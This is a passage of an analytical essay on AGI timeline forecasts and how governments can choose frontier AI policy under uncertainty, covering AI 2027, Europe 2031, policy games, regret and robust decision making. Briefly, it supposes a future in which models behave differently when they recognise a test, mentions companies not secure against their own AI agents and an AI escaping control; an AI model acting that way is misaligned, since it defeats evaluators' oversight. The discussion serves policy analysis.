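Forecasts from 2026 are just as far apart. In June the Forecasting Research Institute published a median forecast of 2050 for AGI from its panel of specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich, whose *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 but doesn't define it. Benaich grades his predictions every year, but this one seems hard to grade without a definition.

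In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They use the term for AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They changed their minds because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and three times the historical rate.

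The forecasts for 2027 and 2050 concern different milestones, so both could be right. An adviser who accepted both would have to explain why automated researchers would need more than twenty years to master the rest of office work. Scarce hardware or data might be the reason, but a simpler explanation is that the panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate.

Forecasts of fast AI progress have recently proved more accurate than forecasts of slow progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they promised within six months tended to take between six and 18. The experts also disagreed widely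 with one another. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2025 whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter at only 30.

Todd's comparison is a good reason not to dismiss company leaders' predictions just because they profit from them. But it covers a short period of rapid progress, in which anyone who always expects rapid progress would have done well. Forecasters of all kinds look worse over a longer period. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had already failed.

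Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that chips improve at a regular rate became a shared schedule for the industry, because every company knew it would fall behind if it missed the target. A forecast of early AGI could similarly attract money and talent and bring AGI closer, or it could frighten a government into slowing development. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a November article for Defense One's defence readers, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. If officials act on such a warning and superintelligent AI doesn't arrive that year, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the response worked.

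The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is useful to an adviser, who needs to know what would happen without the policy she is proposing. But she has to tell the official that the forecast assumes no government will intervene, because it is easy to misread as a prediction that governments are unable to.

### AI 2027 and its moving dates

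*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents forecasts as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and repeated the process. The published version has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down. The team said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and weren't recommending anything.

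Writing a scenario of this kind means describing events that could be skipped when predicting only a date. If OpenBrain's systems can do research by a certain month, the writers have to decide how many chips the company owns by then, whether China has stolen the model, and what the White House knows. Readers can look for contradictions in these details and later compare them with what happened.

The title *AI 2027* misled people. In April 2025 the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but that AGI would more likely than not come later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 their medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the beginning of 2035, and several newspapers reported a delay from 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the newspapers had compared an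 old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, both men then brought their median forecasts for AGI forward by about a year and a half, mainly because AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than they expected. By November they were predicting automated researchers in 2027. Forecasters ought to revise when the evidence changes, and these two kept unusually good records of their revisions. But a minister who had based a programme's deadlines on their central estimate would have had to change those deadlines three times in 19 months.

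The arithmetic behind one revision shows why the dates are so unstable. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, to predict when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The simple version of the model assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is *u* today, has to reach *U*, and the doubling time is *d* months, the wait is

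*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. On these estimates, the target would be reached in about 21 months, or roughly May 2028.

The weak point is the estimate of today's uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, and putting that into the formula shortens the wait to 13 months. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected a lot from AI were less likely to take part. An uplift of 1.04 would put the milestone in spring 2030, so disagreement about current uplift alone moves the date by more than two and a half years. Programmers' own impressions don't resolve this disagreement. In an earlier METR trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them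 19 per cent slower.

The project also estimated the date from companies' revenue and from the length of tasks AI can complete, and got similar answers. The authors found the agreement encouraging. But they chose the inputs to all three methods and conceded that they might have unconsciously picked estimates that confirmed what they already thought, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

The scenario's predictions about technology have held up fairly well. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and by August the project's estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. The scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened, as was its prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind.

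The political predictions in *AI 2027* were less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese leadership has merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this. By then, OpenBrain is also secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The authors doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI deserved the same security rating, because the companies weren't yet secure against their own AI agents. An adviser can reasonably use *AI 2027* to ask what her government would do if AI research were automated next year. Its account of how Beijing would react is much weaker evidence, and many recommendations about export controls or sabotage depend on it.

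### Europe 2031 and the case against persuasive stories

*Europe 2031* borrowed the format to argue for a programme. A group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, including Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos, published it in June 2026. A professional writer helped turn it into a novella with two fictional protagonists.

In the story, Europe underestimates AI and relies on inferior European models in the name of sovereignty. An open model as capable as Claude Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware attacks in 2027, and organisations that had switched to European AI suffer most. The United States and China then ban open frontier models. In 2029 Washington starts to ration access to American AI by country and halves most of Europe's allocation of computing power. Foreign companies buy up failing European carmakers. By 2031 the White House is trying to take control of ASML, the Dutch company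 whose machines the whole AI race depends on. Europe's only options are to become an American protectorate, turn to China or decline alone.

The authors make five recommendations. The largest is to build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity in Europe with American providers, on terms that keep it under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier AI. The other four are a coalition of middle powers, Danish-style labour markets that retrain workers instead of preserving their jobs, investment in robotics, and a positive vision of what AI can do for society.

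Frederike Kaltheuner, an analyst of European technology policy, shares the authors' frustration with Europe's slowness but objects that their story describes in detail what happens if Europe fails to act on a true forecast, and not what happens if it acts on a false one. She calculates that meeting their target of 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power would mean going from about 2 gigawatts to 55 in five years. Running continuously, 55 gigawatts would use around 480 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than Germany consumed in 2024.

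Kaltheuner identifies five premises that all have to hold:

- AI transforms the whole economy within years;
- the best models keep a real and lasting lead;
- that lead makes their owners rich;
- countries that use the best models gain more than they pay for them;
- Europe can still compete in robotics.

If each of the five had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would be true about one time in six. The second looked weak when she wrote, because the gap between the best models and the next tier had shrunk from one or two years to three or four months. METR's later estimate makes it more plausible that the leaders will pull away, which was only an assumption in the story.

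Her sharpest criticism is that the plot undermines the recommendations. In the plot, the American government cuts Europe's computing allocation in 2029 as a routine decision about a scarce resource, and no agreement stops it. Yet the recommendations rely on guarantees from the same government. The proposal has some value, because data centres in Rotterdam would be harder to ration than those in Virginia, but American companies would still own the models running in Rotterdam.

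Sarah Weiler's *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* concentrates on values. Weiler, who researches how foreign policy deals with inconclusive evidence, argues that the story takes several contestable judgements for granted, namely that the quick gains from deregulation matter more than environmental and social standards, that global competition is inevitable, and that Europe must join rapid AI development and can't resist it. She sketches an equally plausible story that, read alone, would lead someone to want the opposite policy. In it, Europe builds the data centres, weakens its standards, gives up on international efforts to slow AI down, and remains just as dependent on the United States.

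A commenter defended the scenario by replying that a fire alarm is not a fire-safety report. A story exists to make people act, and this one may well have started the debate that Weiler wants. Weiler largely accepted that stories have this use but answered that acting in a badly chosen direction can be worse than doing nothing. *Europe 2031* had already stated that its narrow focus on sovereignty was deliberate, because a Europe without leverage can't reduce any of AI's other risks, and that its fiction was not meant as a shield from criticism.

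The defence fails because *Europe 2031* does more than raise the alarm. It also asks governments for an investment without precedent in peacetime Europe, and anyone who asks for that owes readers the safety report as well. Kaltheuner's experience suggests that the story moved officials before anyone had checked its premises. Within weeks, she writes, elite discussion had shifted from how Europe could become sovereign to how it could get access to frontier models at any cost. Yet after nearly every closed meeting, someone asked her privately for the other side of the argument.

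Readers are less likely to mistake a scenario for a forecast when they are given several. In *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025) worked with 21 experts to construct two futures for 2045 and reason backwards from them. The Centre for Future Generations used five scenarios. However many scenarios a report includes, all of them will probably leave out whatever none of the contributors thought of.

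### What players' choices show about governments

In a policy game, players have to make decisions as the situation changes. RAND ran a series of these games, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes some of them. The players acted as senior American officials advising the president as AGI approached. Sarma and colleagues report that the advice in the 2024 games varied greatly depending on how the players defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

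*Intelligence Rising*, a game whose designers include the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin, gives more weight to competition. Teams represent governments and AI companies. Over several rounds they choose research projects and policies, some in secret, and facilitators decide the outcomes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

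These games are weak evidence that real governments would race and then sign weak treaties. The players know that nobody will die and that the game ends in the afternoon. They don't have an electorate, a rival ministry or twenty years of dealings with the other side. People who sign up for a game about AI catastrophe probably also take the subject more seriously than most ministers do. Most importantly, the designers decide how fast AI improves and how easily a team can cheat. If the rules make secret research easy, treaties will fail in most games, and the failures will reflect the rules more than how the Chinese government would behave. The findings from *Intelligence Rising* also depend on what the facilitators noticed and remembered, and nobody ran the same game with different rules to see whether the same pattern appeared.

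Games are much better evidence that something can happen. Suppose a draft treaty limits large data centres, and a team playing China evades it by spreading its training run over forty small ones. The treaty has that loophole no matter who found it, so its drafters should close it. Similarly, if a dozen experienced officials can't agree on which agency has the authority to shut down a data centre, that confusion exists today. The RAND result likewise shows that a government should settle what it means by AGI before a crisis, since officials who define it differently will give the president conflicting advice without knowing why.

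Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. *AI 2027* drew partly on war games, so an adviser who cites a game and the scenario as separate support for her view of how a race would unfold may be relying on a single set of assumptions.

### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Historical cases show what governments and companies did when the consequences were real. The best-known use of such cases in frontier AI policy is the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for expert advice after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group that wrote the report.

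Each of its main cases supports a different part of the argument. The founders of the internet paid little attention to security in their early design decisions, and the weaknesses became expensive to remove once everyone depended on the system. The group inferred that early choices about AI could be just as hard to reverse. Tobacco companies learned from their own research that smoking was dangerous and hid this from the public for decades, which supports making companies disclose what they know and letting outsiders check it. Oil companies' scientists made good projections of global warming while the industry publicly cast doubt on them. This case also shows that a model can be sound evidence about a harm before it occurs, and the group added that nobody needed to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do enormous damage.

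The group concluded from these and other cases that California should "trust but verify". It favoured public disclosure of safety practices, independent testing with legal protection for the testers, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents. It didn't endorse a particular bill, but later that year California enacted SB 53, a law that included several of these ideas.

The tobacco comparison supports disclosure well because, plausibly, companies in both industries see their test results and the public doesn't. It is less helpful when the company doesn't know either. A cigarette maker could measure tar and count cancers, but an AI developer may release a model without having discovered what it can do. Disclosure can't reveal what nobody has found, so independent testing is the more important half of the recommendation.

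Tobacco and oil are also cases in which the warnings proved right. An adviser who looks only at such cases will conclude that governments should always act on early warnings. She should also look for cases in which people feared a technology and regulated it heavily without much benefit, and ask whether officials could have told the two kinds of case apart at the time.

People who disagree about how fast AI will spread can all find support in history. Sarma and colleagues note that factories in the United States took two to four decades to become noticeably more productive after they began to adopt electricity, and people who expect slow change often cite this. People who expect rapid change just as often cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. Both facts can be true because trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory around electric motors. An adviser has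 to say which of the two cases her policy resembles. ChatGPT is the closer comparison if she is worried about criminals using a new model to hack hospitals, while electricity is probably closer if she is planning pensions for workers whose jobs may disappear.

### Asking experts which policies they want

Some surveys ask experts directly what governments or companies should do. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked about funding for possible goals, and slightly under half of the people its organisers chose to invite responded. A person might welcome funding for a goal because it is neglected, or oppose more funding because others already pay for it, so a high rating doesn't mean the goal matters most. The survey is now mainly a historical record of what one community wanted around the time ChatGPT appeared, before most governments took an interest in frontier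 AI.

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, reports a survey on more specific measures. They sent 92 experts 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, and 51 responded, from the companies, universities and civil society. Ninety-eight per cent of respondents agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and employ people to attack their own systems.

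Agreement on that scale helps an adviser who expects an official to object that the idea is extreme. It is poor evidence that the measure will work, because hardly any company had tried most of these measures for long and respondents had few results to judge by. Respondents also didn't have to weigh the measures against their drawbacks. Almost anyone will support an audit when the form mentions no drawbacks, but support may fall if the audit delays a release by three months while a competitor goes ahead. A better survey would have respondents say how much delay an audit is worth and what finding should stop a release. Experts who agree about audits in general are most likely to disagree about these details, and an official has to settle them to write the rule.

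## Testing options against several futures

An adviser who cannot predict the future can still work out how each policy option would do in several possible futures. She then needs a rule for choosing between the options. Reasonable rules can favour different policies even when everyone agrees about the results, and adding another future can change which policy a rule favours.

### Expected value and regret

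In this invented example, a government has three options for dealing with frontier AI. It can require companies to get a licence before training their most capable models, build the capacity to test models itself and leave the companies alone for now, or wait. AI progress might plateau, continue steadily, or speed up sharply because AI systems have started to do AI research on their own. The scores below, also made up, show how well the country would do under each option in each future.

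| Option | Plateau | Steady progress | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| License now | −4 | 2 | 8 |
| Build testing capacity | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | −10 |

Licensing does badly if AI progress plateaus, because it burdens companies whose models would never have been dangerous, but in a takeoff it works better than any other option on the list. Waiting is harmless in a plateau but disastrous in a takeoff, because the government would have neither the rules nor the staff to respond.

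The *expected value* of an option is the average of its scores, weighted by how likely each future is. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a plateau at 20 per cent, steady progress at 30 and a takeoff at 50. Licensing is then worth

0.2 × (−4) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 3.8.

Testing capacity is worth 3.5 and waiting −4.7, so licensing is narrowly the best option and she should recommend it. But if she keeps the plateau at 20 per cent, testing capacity becomes the better choice once the chance of a takeoff falls below 44 per cent, and forecasts of AI progress are far too imprecise to distinguish a 50 per cent chance from a 40 per cent one.

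An option's *regret* in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any option gets in that future, so calculating it doesn't require probabilities. In a takeoff, licensing has the best score, 8, so testing capacity has a regret of 3 and waiting has a regret of 18.

| Option | Plateau | Steady progress | Takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License now | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
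| Build testing capacity | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 18 | 18 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as *minimax regret*. Under this rule, testing capacity is the best choice. Two advisers who agree on every score can therefore give different advice if only one of them trusts the probabilities.

Minimax regret suits an official who expects an inquiry afterwards, since an inquiry will compare what she did with what she could have done. But it gives a very unlikely future as much weight as a likely one, and the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a worldwide pause, which scores −12 in a plateau, −6 with steady progress and 12 in a takeoff. Its largest regret is 12, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best takeoff score from 8 to 12, which raises the regret of testing capacity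 there to 7 and that of licensing to 4. The rule now selects licensing, although the scores for licensing and testing capacity haven't changed.

Adding a future can have the same effect. Suppose the original three options are also scored against a fourth future, in which tests no longer reveal what models can do, perhaps because models behave differently when they recognise a test. A licensing authority can still refuse any model it doesn't understand, so licensing scores −3. A testing agency would pass dangerous models as safe, leaving the government no better off than if it had waited, so testing capacity and waiting both score −8. The largest regret of testing capacity rises to 5 while that of licensing stays at 4, so licensing wins.

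An opponent of licensing can reply with a fifth future, in which the biggest companies capture the licensing authority and use it against smaller rivals. If licensing scores −9 there and the other options score 0, licensing's largest regret becomes 9 and testing capacity is ahead again. Whoever chooses the futures has a great deal of influence over the recommendation, and the rule doesn't limit which futures they can include.

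It is more useful to ask how likely the fourth future would have to be to change an adviser's choice. An adviser who thinks the first three futures equally likely prefers testing capacity to licensing, by 2.7 to 2. She should switch to licensing if she thinks the chance that tests will fail is above about 12 per cent. She can ask people who test models to estimate that chance.

### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

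Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND built a method around questions of this kind. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe *robust decision making* as ordinary analysis run backwards. Analysts usually predict the future and then recommend the best action for it. If the people involved can't agree on the prediction, they argue about that instead of the decision, and if they do agree, they may all be wrong together. Robust decision making begins with a plan and looks for the conditions under which it fails. It has four steps:

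1. Officials, analysts and the people affected agree on their goals, the choices open to them and what they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, and record how the plan does.
3. They search the results statistically for the combination of conditions that best separates the failures from the successes.
4. They compare ways to fix the weakness and show officials what each would cost.

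The group then revises the plan and repeats the process until it settles on a robust option. In frontier AI policy, a *robust option* does acceptably well in every scenario considered. Lempert and colleagues use a slightly weaker standard, which requires good performance over a wide range of futures.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, used the method on its 2005 plan. The plan relied on increasing groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water by 600 per cent, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested it in 200 cases with different climates, costs and degrees of success in carrying out the plan. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

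The third step showed that costs rose that far only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, noticeably less of it reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could then compare remedies. If it kept the same plan but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acted when it grew too large, the number of failures dropped to about 30. Adding some early work on recycling and on storing water from wet years reduced that to 25, and the agency chose that version.

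Most of the improvement came from the commitment to check and adjust. This is encouraging for adaptive AI policy, but the model was built on the assumption that the agency would act when the gap appeared. A water agency with five years between reviews and a measurable shortage probably will act, but a legislature may not if the test result is disputed and the company denies there is a problem.

A second case is closer to AI policy because the most important uncertainty was political. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress guaranteed insurers against very large terrorist losses. Before Congress renewed the guarantee in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office calculated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the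 share of uninsured losses a future Congress would pay. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay none of them. At almost any other level of compensation, the guarantee saved taxpayers money because more owners would have insurance and fewer would need compensation.

The search in the third step makes the choice of scenarios less arbitrary, since the failures in the model determine which futures people discuss. But it can still miss a future, because analysts decide what to vary. If nobody had included the reliability of tests in the model, no number of runs would have revealed that tests might stop working.

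The method also needs a model that connects policies to outcomes. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) argues that a quest for predictions can be counterproductive, but its subject is climate change, where physics at least limits how rainfall can respond to warming. Nobody has a comparable model of how a licensing law affects the chance that an AI system escapes control. An analyst could still build a model and vary its assumptions, since robust decision making doesn't require a model that predicts well. But the model would have to include guesses about how the Chinese government reacts and how fast AI speeds up AI research, and the results would mostly follow from those guesses.

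### Scoring options without a model

The Centre for Future Generations took a simpler route in its 2026 study of policies for Europe. CFG had already developed five scenarios in workshops with experts:

- **Plateau.** AI runs into diminishing returns, Europe catches up, and openly available models spread.
- **Big AI.** Progress continues, but a few dominant companies control the best systems and can dictate terms.
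- **Arms Race.** The United States and China compete over AI, tighten export controls and press Europe to take sides.
- **Diplomacy.** A serious accident, or convincing evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to negotiate standards, inspections and perhaps a pause.
- **Takeoff.** AI systems fully automate their own research and improve faster and faster.

CFG's staff drew up a longlist of more than forty policies, mostly from the institute's earlier work. Seven of them independently scored each policy from one to three for urgency, political tractability and difficulty of implementation, and noted the scenarios in which it would be especially useful or harmful. They also recorded their confidence in recommending each policy, and each voted for ten favourites. CFG kept twenty policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged a policy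 as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a significant downside in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on the scenario. Flagged policies needed closer attention in those scenarios, but CFG could still recommend them.

The twenty include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, "special compute zones" where data centres get permits faster, a high-security European data centre, and partnerships with countries such as Japan and Canada. One of the highest priorities is a single European capital market, which CFG rates as very urgent but politically unpromising and hard to carry out. CFG gives a reason for wanting it in each scenario. In Big AI and Arms Race, for example, whoever can raise the most money has the strongest position, and in a plateau Europe would still need funds to put AI to use.

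Scores of this kind are good for catching a policy that would obviously backfire in one of the scenarios. Scoring also requires an institute to write down why it thinks a policy is useful in each future, so a critic can dispute a particular entry, such as the claim that European data centres would be useful in a takeoff.

The ratings can't show how much a policy helps. If a capital market is rated "critical" in one scenario and "valuable" in another, nobody can calculate its regret, because the words have no common scale. Agreement among the evaluators also isn't strong evidence that they are right, because the same institute wrote the scenarios, compiled the longlist and employed all seven evaluators, who probably share many assumptions about AI and Europe.

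The rule for flags is also likely to miss risks that only a specialist would see. Suppose a policy has a real downside and each evaluator independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing it. The chance that at least three of the seven notice it, and so that the policy is flagged, is only about 35 per cent. A single well-argued warning from the one evaluator who knows about semiconductors may deserve more attention than three vague ones.

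Looking for policies that do well in every scenario also has a drawback. CFG says that its list may omit important policies because they suit only one scenario. Plans for shutting down a data centre in an emergency, for example, would be of little use in a plateau but perhaps more useful than anything else on the list in a takeoff. An adviser who selects only robust options can therefore fail to prepare for the worst case.

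CFG also tells governments to adopt the policies together, because they depend on one another. A "CERN for AI", a large public research institution modelled on the European physics laboratory, would need the computing power that the special zones are meant to attract. But the evaluators scored each policy separately, and CFG acknowledges that its method doesn't capture these connections. The scores are therefore better evidence for the individual policies than for the claim that Europe needs the whole package, which would cost more. The evaluators also took each scenario as given, although some policies would make one scenario more likely than another. For example, equipment for verifying international agreements is useful in the Diplomacy scenario and also makes diplomacy more likely to succeed.

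CFG's study gives two different lists of its six most urgent policies. Both include capital markets, computing power, AI-based cyber defence and safety research. The summary adds hiring experts and research on making models harder to misuse, while the conclusion adds simpler digital regulation and a stronger position in semiconductors. This inconsistency matters mainly because the scoring was supposed to distinguish "urgent" policies from "very urgent" ones.

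### Preparing too much or too little

RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting sorts policies by a single uncertainty, when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues begin with a common argument for acting early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvise. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s has only bought testing equipment and trained experts sooner than necessary, and both are useful anyway.

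The review gives equal space to the case against acting early. Money and attention spent on speculative dangers aren't available for present ones. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage open-source development, and may stop people from using AI to defend against attacks. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the research projects that never started. The argument for acting early also sets no limit on safety spending, since an advocate can defend any increase by pointing to a catastrophe it might prevent.

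In the invented example, the two sides disagree about the plateau column. People who want to act early think preparing for a takeoff that never comes lowers the score by a point or two. Their opponents think the loss is much larger and mostly invisible. Which side is right depends heavily on the type of preparation. The cost of a team of government testers is their salaries, while a licensing law can shut out a company that nobody has heard of yet.

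Sarma and colleagues divide policies into two groups. Some are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different technology: expert staff, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums where governments can coordinate. Others depend on the timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs only if it isn't. Officials who choose a policy of the second kind should say which assumption it depends on and plan to review it.

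They also recommend different timing for different policy areas. Security policy should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, because a model that helps people design pathogens is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments therefore need access to models before release, and should base their security planning on the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, but only if the government has already set up the means to deliver it, since expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislation. Support for domestic AI research should continue regardless of the forecasts, because laboratories and skills take years to build.

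This last piece of advice holds up if the date changes, but not if many other assumptions do. If MIRI is right that alignment is very hard, faster AI research makes things worse in both 2030 and 2050. Testing a policy against different dates therefore doesn't show how it would do if alignment is very hard. An adviser would need to test that separately, and support for frontier research would probably fail.

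The advice is also less useful on short timelines, as the review acknowledges. Some company leaders expect human-level AI by 2029 or sooner. If they are right, many of the preparations would come too late. Policies that hold "on any timeline" do so only if there is enough time to build them. A government worried about the next two years should start with what it can do in months, such as borrowing experts from universities and signing access agreements with companies.

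Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding when to change course by using a *trigger*, an observable event meant to start a review or a planned response. Their examples include an AI system that completes multi-week software projects on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would require officials to reconsider plans that assume a long wait.

They advise against treating such events as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to last for years, and policy hardly changed. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Starting a review is a more modest and therefore more realistic aim. The second trigger may be hard to use in practice, because the companies know how much of their research AI does and, as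 the review notes, may be reluctant to share the figure.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) draws similar advice from the regulation of climate, finance and public health. It recommends giving policymakers the resources to act early and scale up their action, and making rules that respond quickly to changing conditions. The emphasis on early action is useful for correcting plans that consist only of preparation.

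### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* turns the search for robust policies into a complete strategy of building capacity first and regulating later if necessary. Winter and Bullock rest it on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years.
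2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society can't wait until the technology exists.

The first assumption is less demanding than it looks. Bullock (2026) restates the argument with a period of about 15 years and addresses it to anyone who sees even a small chance of such AI. The third assumption is aimed at libertarians. Winter and Bullock point out that nobody wants private citizens to be allowed to buy nuclear weapons, and argue that people who reject all AI regulation usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become that powerful.

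The fourth assumption makes the strategy urgent, but it is only partly true. CFG recommends Britain's AI Safety Institute as a model for other countries because it recruited people from industry so quickly. But legal powers, secure channels for sharing secrets and habits of cooperation between agencies take longer. If these take five years and transformative AI arrives in two, the strategy leaves a government with half-built institutions and no rules, and stricter rules today would have been better.

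Most measures Winter and Bullock recommend would give governments more information. Companies would publish their safety plans and report more sensitive details to a federal agency, and auditors would later check both. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers even if their employer has broken no law, as American law does for railway workers who report hazardous conditions. Governments would also pay for testing, hire many more experts than they currently need, keep specialists in reserve for emergencies, and write security standards for AI companies.

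One recommendation is that agencies, rather than legislatures, define which models a law covers. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base version apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could have passed another bill.

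The essay's history is more selective. It praises the American government for leaving the early internet alone and contrasts this with a 1992 law on home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete. The California report drew the opposite lesson from the internet's weak early security. Both are partly right, since light regulation helped the internet grow and some early attention to security might have added little burden.

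The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on these preparations, and that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted would still be worth taking. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify nearly any precaution. The reasoning is more acceptable for money than for political capital. By the essay's count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a bill with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would probably displace a better one.

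The idea of an option comes from finance, and others have used it to argue for doing less. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute compares a regulator to a company that can postpone an investment until it knows more. A legislature that passes an AI bill today gives up the chance to pass a better one later, so the value of that chance counts against the bill. Rinehart adds that the United States already has hundreds of federal rules and standards relevant to AI, along with consumer protection and product recall powers.

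The invented example shows how much waiting could be worth. A government that could find out which future it was in before choosing would score 0 in a plateau, 4 with steady progress and 8 in a takeoff, an average of 5.2 under the adviser's original probabilities. The best choice without that knowledge averaged 3.8, so knowing the future is worth at most 1.4 points. But the government gains those points only if it finds out while it can still act. If it has waited without hiring anyone, it may learn that a takeoff has begun and be unable to issue licences.

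The existing powers Rinehart cites would help with fraud or a defective product, but much less with a model that its developer hasn't released. Rinehart also argues that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. If so, someone has to do the detecting, which is a good reason to fund the testers Winter and Bullock want.

### Three objections to radical optionality

AI companies have reasons to like this strategy. Winter and Bullock deliberately chose measures that cost companies almost nothing, and taxpayers would pay for most of them. They say companies accepted the basic idea of a reporting rule proposed under President Biden. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. The concern that the approach is convenient for industry came up in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview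 with Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*.

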